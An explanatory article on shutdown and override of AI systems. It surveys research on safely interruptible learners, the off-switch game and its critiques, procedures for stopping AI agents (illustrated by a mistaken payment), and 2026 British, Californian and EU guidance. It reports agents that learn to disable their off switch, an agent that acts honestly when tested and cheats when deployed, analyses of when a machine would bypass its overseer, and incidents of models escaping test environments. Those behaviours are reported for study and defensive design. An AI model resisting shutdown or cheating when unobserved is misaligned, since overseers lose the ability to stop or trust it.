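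Whether the robot then ignores the interruptions depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken, even if a person forced it. Outside the warehouse, the best action is to fetch a box, worth 1, so Q-learning values going out at 1 (ignoring any discount for delay) and the robot goes out despite the rain. Sarsa averages the fetched boxes with the forced shutdowns and values going out at 0.5, so the robot stays inside.

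Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be repaired by updating its estimates with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs assume that the reward correctly describes the task and that the robot can always get back to any earlier situation. They apply only in the limit of endless training, so they guarantee nothing about a robot early in its training. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without estimating values, can be made safe as easily.

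### Which learning rules ignore an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied that question with a more general model, in which a human override, a built-in limit or a damaged motor may make the machine carry out a different action from the one its policy chose. They compared four learning rules in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor could halt the agent on the way to its goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made its later actions partly random.

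| Learning rule | What it counts as coming next | Disabled its off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the machine carried out, override included | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares the total rewards of whole policies | Yes | No |

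How a learning rule responds to an override depends on whether its calculation includes the override's effect. Earlier researchers suspected that the difference was between on-policy methods, which learn the value of the behaviour they are following, and off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one behaviour while following another. That explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignored the off switch.

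As the whisky example shows, a learning rule that ignores a supervisor's interference has the drawback of also ignoring the agent's own drunkenness. It would likewise ignore the wear a robot causes to its own gripper. Designers can handle both overrides and damage correctly only if they can record an override as a change to the agent's action and damage as a change in the world.

A learner may also respond to oversight by changing how its behavior appears to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and could cheat in either. The reward for honest work was 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for cheating was 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and, if it cheated there, forced it to abort with a penalty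 of 3.

Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat, and were stopped every time. The Empirical Sarsa agent avoided being stopped by staying in simulation and cheating there. Evolution strategies produced an agent that worked honestly in simulation and cheated in reality, and it received the most reward. Each rule gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt call the two rules that received the least reward arguably the most preferable, because their open cheating showed the supervisor that the reward was faulty.

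### Would a machine that understands the switch keep it?

Learning rules that ignore the override keep the switch usable. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that takes the switch fully into account would have a reason to leave it working. In the paper's model, a robot serves a person's interests but is unsure what they are. It can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait so that the person can stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

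Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

If the robot waits, and a perfect overseer allows every good action and stops every bad one, the bad cases are worth 0 instead of −8. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 3.2 by not disabling the switch, because a press gives it information it didn't have.

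If friction deters the overseer in half of the bad cases, the expected loss from those cases is 0.4 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.6, so waiting is worth 4.4. Waiting is still better than acting at once, but its advantage halves from 3.2 to 1.6. The table also includes cases where overseers stop good actions by mistake.

| Overseer | Good actions stopped | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting | Better than acting at once (2.8)? |
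|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 6.0 | Yes |
| Deterred by friction | 0% | 50% | 4.4 | Yes |
| Never intervenes | 0% | 0% | 2.8 | No, equal |
| Error-prone, no friction | 30% | 100% | 4.2 | Yes |
| Error-prone, deterred by friction | 30% | 50% | 2.6 | No |

In the last row, the robot estimates that bypassing the switch is better for the person. Friction alone causes this, because without friction, waiting for the same error-prone overseer was better than acting. Friction might also prevent some mistaken stops. If it cut them from 30% to 10%, waiting would be worth 3.8, which is again better than acting but still less than the 4.2 without friction.

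Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that, with a rational overseer, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if there is any chance of a mistaken stop. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot can also be sure and wrong, and making it artificially unsure leads it to choose worse actions. They concluded that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

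### What the critics reject

The off-switch result depends on assumptions that later work has questioned. The model has a single round, asking carries no penalty, and the robot shares the person's goals exactly. In the example above, a delay that reduced the payoff by 4 units would make waiting for even a perfect overseer worse than acting, since 6 − 4 is less than 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted another limit, that the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejected their assumptions about the shape of the robot's uncertainty and the pattern of human error as typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error.

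Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, disputes the assumption that the robot learns the person's true preference when the person answers. Suppose a digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because the user accepts 90% of the time, at an average value of 45, and otherwise the result is 0. The gain from asking is only 0.5, so the assistant does better not to ask if it mishears more than about 1.2% of the answers.

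Neth also objects that a machine may not value information at all. The result needs an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it. Designers may have good reasons to build such cautious agents.

The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

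| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running it is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then 1. The assistant can raise it to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The best plan therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though both sides are rational and want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

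Designers of override controls can accept these objections and still use the off-switch result as a list of things that weaken a machine's reason to defer. The list includes noise, delay and friction, all of which they can reduce. But they cannot count on uncertainty alone to keep a capable machine from bypassing its switch, so the switch also needs a path that the machine cannot block.

### Learning the correction without learning to avoid it

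Training on takeovers is compatible with safe interruptibility if the software learns from the content of the correction and does not treat the takeover itself as a penalty. The two seem to conflict because training on takeovers uses each one as evidence that the robot did something wrong, while a safely interruptible robot learns as if nobody would interrupt it again.

A system can learn from what the person changed. *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021) describes robots whose commands are the sum of a planned action and a person's adjustment. A person watching a robot sand an aircraft part can make it press harder or move more slowly while it keeps working. The software then has the size and direction of the correction, which is much more useful for training than knowing only that someone intervened.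 *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar interface, CR-DAgger, which records small adjustments without interrupting the robot.

To keep a takeover from acting as a penalty, the designer has to deduct nothing from the reward when it happens and use a learning rule that leaves possible future takeovers out of its estimates, as Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do. Marking the moments before a takeover as bad needs more care, because it measures the robot's mistakes by the person's reaction. If the chlorine operator tends to step in when the pump's display passes 80%, a learner that counts those moments as bad may settle at 79%, which keeps the operator away whether or not the dose is right. Scoring the same moments by the chlorine later measured in the water removes that shortcut. The software can use the takeover to find the moments to examine and the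 outcome to decide whether they were bad.

Ignoring overrides completely would be a poor alternative, since the system may keep attempting the action the supervisor stopped, as Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning agents did. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that someone who has corrected a robot may assume it won't make the same mistake twice. Learning the content of the correction meets that expectation, especially if the robot updates at once. If it updates in batches, the person may not be able to tell which correction it learned from.

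A robot may also learn to stall if people finish the job whenever it does and the robot is rewarded for the finished work. Orseau and Armstrong therefore wanted agents that neither prevent nor seek interruptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets the same requirement in *The Shutdown Problem*, and proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage its own shutdown. In a milder case, a robot asks for a handover when it can't handle a task. Designers can allow such requests if they don't reward the robot for work that the person then does.

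Designers can also penalise interference with the off switch directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a penalty on any action that permanently removes future options, such as disabling the switch. The robot is then penalised for making itself impossible to stop, but not for being stopped. This works only if the designer's measure of lost options covers the kind of interference involved. A penalty on disabling the switch would not have caught the agent that behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality, because that agent never touched a switch.

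Some interruptions should affect what the robot does. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its owners stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. A robot that learned to act as if nobody would stop it might be carrying a box halfway across the yard at 1:59. Its owners would want it to put the box down before 2 a.m., without trying to postpone the stop. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

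## How do these requirements apply to AI agents?

Stopping an AI agent does not necessarily stop everything it has started. An AI agent is software that receives a goal and access to other systems and chooses its own steps. Programs it started may still be running, and it may have scheduled jobs for the next morning. It can also leave unfinished work on computers that its owner does not control, where the work may be harder to notice than a box left in the yard by a stopped warehouse robot.

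An agent consists of a model and a harness, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains. The model decides what to do. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions the agent can take. A person can therefore tell the model to stop or make the harness refuse to carry out its actions. Telling the model to stop works only if the model processes the request, just as selecting "manual" on the chlorine controller's own screen works only if the controller does. Blocking actions in the harness works even if the model has misunderstood the request. Neither method recalls an instruction that another company's computer has already accepted.

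The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

### A payment order sent before the stop

Suppose the waterworks uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 10:00 the agent misreads an invoice and orders the bank to pay €48,000 instead of €4,800. The bank accepts the order and will carry it out at 11:00. The agent has also started a second process to process the other invoices, which is still running, and has scheduled a job to pay new ones at 6:00 the next morning. At 10:05 a clerk notices the wrong amount and presses stop.

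| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The agent sends no more orders itself | The order at the bank, the second process and the morning job |
| Stop everything the agent started | The second process and the morning job end, if the clerk finds them | The order at the bank |
| Revoke the agent's access | Nothing can use its account to send new orders | The order at the bank |
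| Cancel the order before 11:00 | The money does not move | Wrong entries in the accounts |
| Ask for the money back after 11:00 | The waterworks recovers the money if the supplier returns it | A delay, and a possible loss |

Revoking access is more reliable than searching for processes to stop, because it also blocks the ones nobody has found. But it does not affect the €48,000, because the bank checked the agent's permission at 10:00. Some services also issue passes that stay valid for a fixed period, so the clerk should check that the old account has stopped working.

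Revoking an agent's access can also make its actions harder to undo. If only the agent's account can cancel its orders, closing that account leaves the clerk to phone the bank. The 737 MAX's cutout switches had the same drawback, because they stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The clerk needs a separate account that can cancel orders, set up before anything goes wrong.

At 10:05 the clerk has 55 minutes to cancel. If the waterworks had used a type of payment that arrives within seconds, noticing the error after five minutes would have been too late, however good the stop button. A business can gain time by having its payment system hold large orders for an hour. The hold works as a veto window, even if the agent is malfunctioning, because the payment system enforces it.

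A stop can also leave work in a bad state. Suppose the agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and someone stops it after 600, leaving neither database complete. An opinion article in Gulf News makes the related point that halting further changes does not correct the ones already made. The stop categories for machinery offer a way to handle this. Cutting the agent off at once resembles category 0. In a version of category 1, the agent loses control of the move immediately, but the database software finishes or undoes the record in progress before it closes the connection. The agent should not finish or undo the record itself if its judgement has failed.

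A restarted agent may also pay an invoice twice. If it was stopped before it recorded the payment in the accounts, the invoice still looks unpaid. Someone should compare the bank's list of orders with the accounts before restarting the agent. Gulf News recommends that businesses check unfinished transactions, correct records and look for scheduled work before a restart. It also advises them to agree, before any incident, who can stop an agent and who can approve a restart.

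The simplest protection is to give the agent less power. Gulf News points out that an agent that reviews invoices does not need permission to release money or change a supplier's bank details. If the waterworks' agent had been limited to preparing orders for the clerk to send, the misread invoice would only have put a wrong number on a screen.

### Testing whether a stop works

Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The article argues that agents should get no access until they pass the drill, and that the drill must include agents working as a team.

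The chance that every agent in a team stops falls as the team grows, which is a reason to test whole teams. If each agent stops properly 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten agents all stop about 90% of the time and a hundred about 37% of the time. Agents often share software, so common-cause failures are also likely. Testing one agent might reveal those, but only testing the whole team would expose a fault in how the agents pass work to one another.

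A useful drill for the payment agent would use a copy of the payment system with one order pending, a second process running and a job scheduled. The clerk would press stop, try to use the agent's old account, check the bank's records and wait until after 6:00 the next morning. Checking only the agent's own status screen would repeat the mistake of trusting a lamp that shows only that the command was sent.

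Some stops should not wait for a person to decide. Gulf News reports that under an OpenAI rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This reverses the usual veto window, because the activity stops if responders cannot settle the matter. However, an agent that sends an order every two minutes would send 15 more during that half hour, so a business that handles money would need a much shorter limit or an immediate block on payments while someone investigates.

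### Asking before each step

Many agents ask their users for permission before they act, and each request is an approval gate. If the payment agent had asked the clerk to approve "€48,000 to the chlorine supplier", the clerk could have noticed the extra zero before the order reached the bank.

There is only weak evidence that people use such chances to intervene well. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has reported that its users approve 93% of permission prompts, but that figure does not show how many errors they miss. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 20 of the requests are harmful. Users who approve 93% refuse 70 requests. If they refuse at random, they stop one or two of the harmful ones on average. If they read carefully, they may stop all 20 and refuse 50 others because they wanted something done differently. To tell these cases apart, someone would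 have to check a sample of the approved requests, just as engineers have to check commands that nobody overrode.

Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect the less careful kind of approval. They describe "approval fatigue", or habituation to permission prompts. Users are also trying to get a task done while judging whether each step is safe. Judging well requires keeping track of the agent's plan, tool choices and past actions, but this information is long, technical and appears faster than people can read it.

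Users cope by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error, which is when the person's check matters most. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may use people's responses to train agents, so careless approvals could reinforce an agent's errors.

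### Letting the agent run under an easy interrupt

The alternative is to let the agent work while the person watches and can stop it at any time. Anthropic's data on Claude Code indicate that people move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

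These figures fit the view that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active supervision. They would also be expected because a user who has to approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user who has switched prompts off can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who found it unmanageable may have given up before they became experienced. Users chose their own method rather than being assigned one, and the figures do not show whether the interruptions prevented harm.

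With an interrupt, a person who looks away from an agent for ten minutes has in effect approved everything it did in that time. The experiments on consent and veto also give little reason to expect people to be much more alert when watching an agent than when answering prompts.

An agent can require approval for some actions and leave the rest open to interruption. Suppose the payment agent takes 200 steps a day, of which 195 are reading and drafting and 5 are payments. Asking for approval at every step produces 200 prompts, and the five for payments look like the other 195. Asking only about payments produces five, few enough for the clerk to compare each with its invoice. The clerk can interrupt the drafting at any time and easily correct it afterwards. An interrupt suits work that is easy to undo and slow to cause harm, and an approval gate suits actions that cannot be undone. The plant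 may run out of chlorine if nobody approves the payment for the next delivery, so unanswered requests should eventually go to someone else.

The gate also has to be outside the agent's instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to tell an agent when to stop and ask for approval. According to DIGIT, it also warns that an agent may lose important instructions during long tasks when software compresses its working record, and that organisations should not rely on prompting alone. If the waterworks' only safeguard is a sentence telling the agent to ask before it pays, losing that sentence removes the safeguard. A payment system that refuses any order without the clerk's approval still works if the agent loses the instruction.

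### Guidance from Britain, California and Microsoft

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Much of the interim advice concerns decisions that organisations should make before they switch an agent on. The first is how much autonomy the agent needs, with a person in the loop, on the loop or out of it (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). The more freely the agent acts, the stronger the other controls have to be, and organisations should not rely on the safety features built into the model.

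The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Gulf News adds that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the link between the agents and the computers that run their models, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. This is like wiring the chlorine plant's stop button into the pump's electrical supply.

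The NCSC also wants agents to run inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can communicate with, and wants outsiders to be able to see easily whose agent is contacting them. In an emergency, a bank that recognises the waterworks' agent can then block it and call the waterworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes earlier advice in which the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company, told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", which is in effect an argument against requiring justification for protective overrides.

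California's plans concern the most powerful models and their developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not itself require a shutdown mechanism. Newsom had vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. One proposal in the new order was for an independent organisation to continually verify that a developer's "kill switch" works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

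The recommendations published on 18 November would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could order a shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it, Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

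Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives more detail on how the shutdown would work. Developers would prepare it with the cloud companies that supply their computers, and independent specialists would test it periodically. It would include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. A state order would stay in force while a company challenged it in court. According to the recommendations, a full shutdown is a last resort, and models already running on other people's servers are hard to switch off.

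Shutting down a whole model has a very wide span of control. It would stop a misbehaving agent, but also every other agent that relied on the same model, perhaps including one helping a hospital or a waterworks. It would not stop copies that other organisations run themselves. Stopping a single faulty agent therefore still requires a control of the kind the NCSC describes.

No part of California's plan had become law by early December 2026. Governor Newsom said in late November that officials had drafted legislation and that lawmakers should pass it within 30 days, before his term ends. Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

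Microsoft's 2026 draft code for its own models requires the models themselves to accept shutdown. A model that does so can help in ways that cutting its connection cannot, for example by listing the orders it has sent and the processes it has started. But this requirement holds only as far as training succeeds, and the NCSC's advice not to rely on built-in safety features applies to it too. An organisation would do best to ask the model to stop and report, and to cut its access whether or not it answers.

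### Article 14 and the British committee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

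Whether an agent falls under Article 14 depends on its use. Software that acts as a safety component in a water supply counts as high-risk, so an agent that controlled the chlorine dose would probably be covered, while one that paid the waterworks' invoices probably would not. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for those the Act lists by use, and to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety rules.

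The right to reverse an output is harder to secure for an agent than for a system that gives advice. An overseer can reverse a recommendation to reject a loan by ignoring it. But once an agent has sent the €48,000 to another company, no feature of the agent can guarantee that the money will come back. A supplier could comply more convincingly by holding such actions until the overseer has had time to object.

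In a report on AI published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee was writing about automated decisions on people, such as those on benefits or job applications. It argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. That is a demanding standard, given how many physicians in the heart-sound experiment accepted wrong answers even after first making their own judgment. The committee's recommendations are addressed to the government and do not change the law.

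Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

### Which links the texts cover

The table compares these texts with the eight links an override needs in order to take effect.

| Link | Where the texts cover it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The control is within reach | The NCSC wants agents to be stoppable at all times; California would make developers demonstrate a shutdown | Who is available at night |
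| One action triggers it | Article 14 mentions a "stop" button | A "similar procedure" could have many steps |
| The agent cannot block it | The NCSC would cut network and model links; California would involve cloud companies | Article 14 does not require a separate path |
| The command outranks others | Microsoft's draft has models accept shutdown; Article 14 lets people override outputs | Instructions that other services have accepted |
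| The system reaches a safe state | Article 14 | What is safe when work is half finished |
| The override holds | California's state orders would survive a court challenge | Scheduled jobs and automatic restarts |
| The person sees the result | Article 14 requires monitoring; California would test shutdowns in advance | Proof that a particular stop worked |
| Restarting is separate | Neither Article 14 nor the governor's summary has a rule | Who checks for unfinished work and approves the restart |

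The texts are strongest on the existence of a stop and the path it takes, and weakest on what happens afterwards, which for an agent includes any payment still pending at the bank. The drill described in Homeland Security News Wire and the advice on restarting in Gulf News would fill part of that gap, but both are commentators' proposals and are not binding.

The consequences for the person who presses the button also get little attention. McClune's (2026) opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override a system, while the systems penalise that same person. It offers no measurements, but the evidence from the Polish job centres is consistent with this argument. A clerk whose manager criticises every needless stop will hesitate to press the button, even if the button passes every test in the table.
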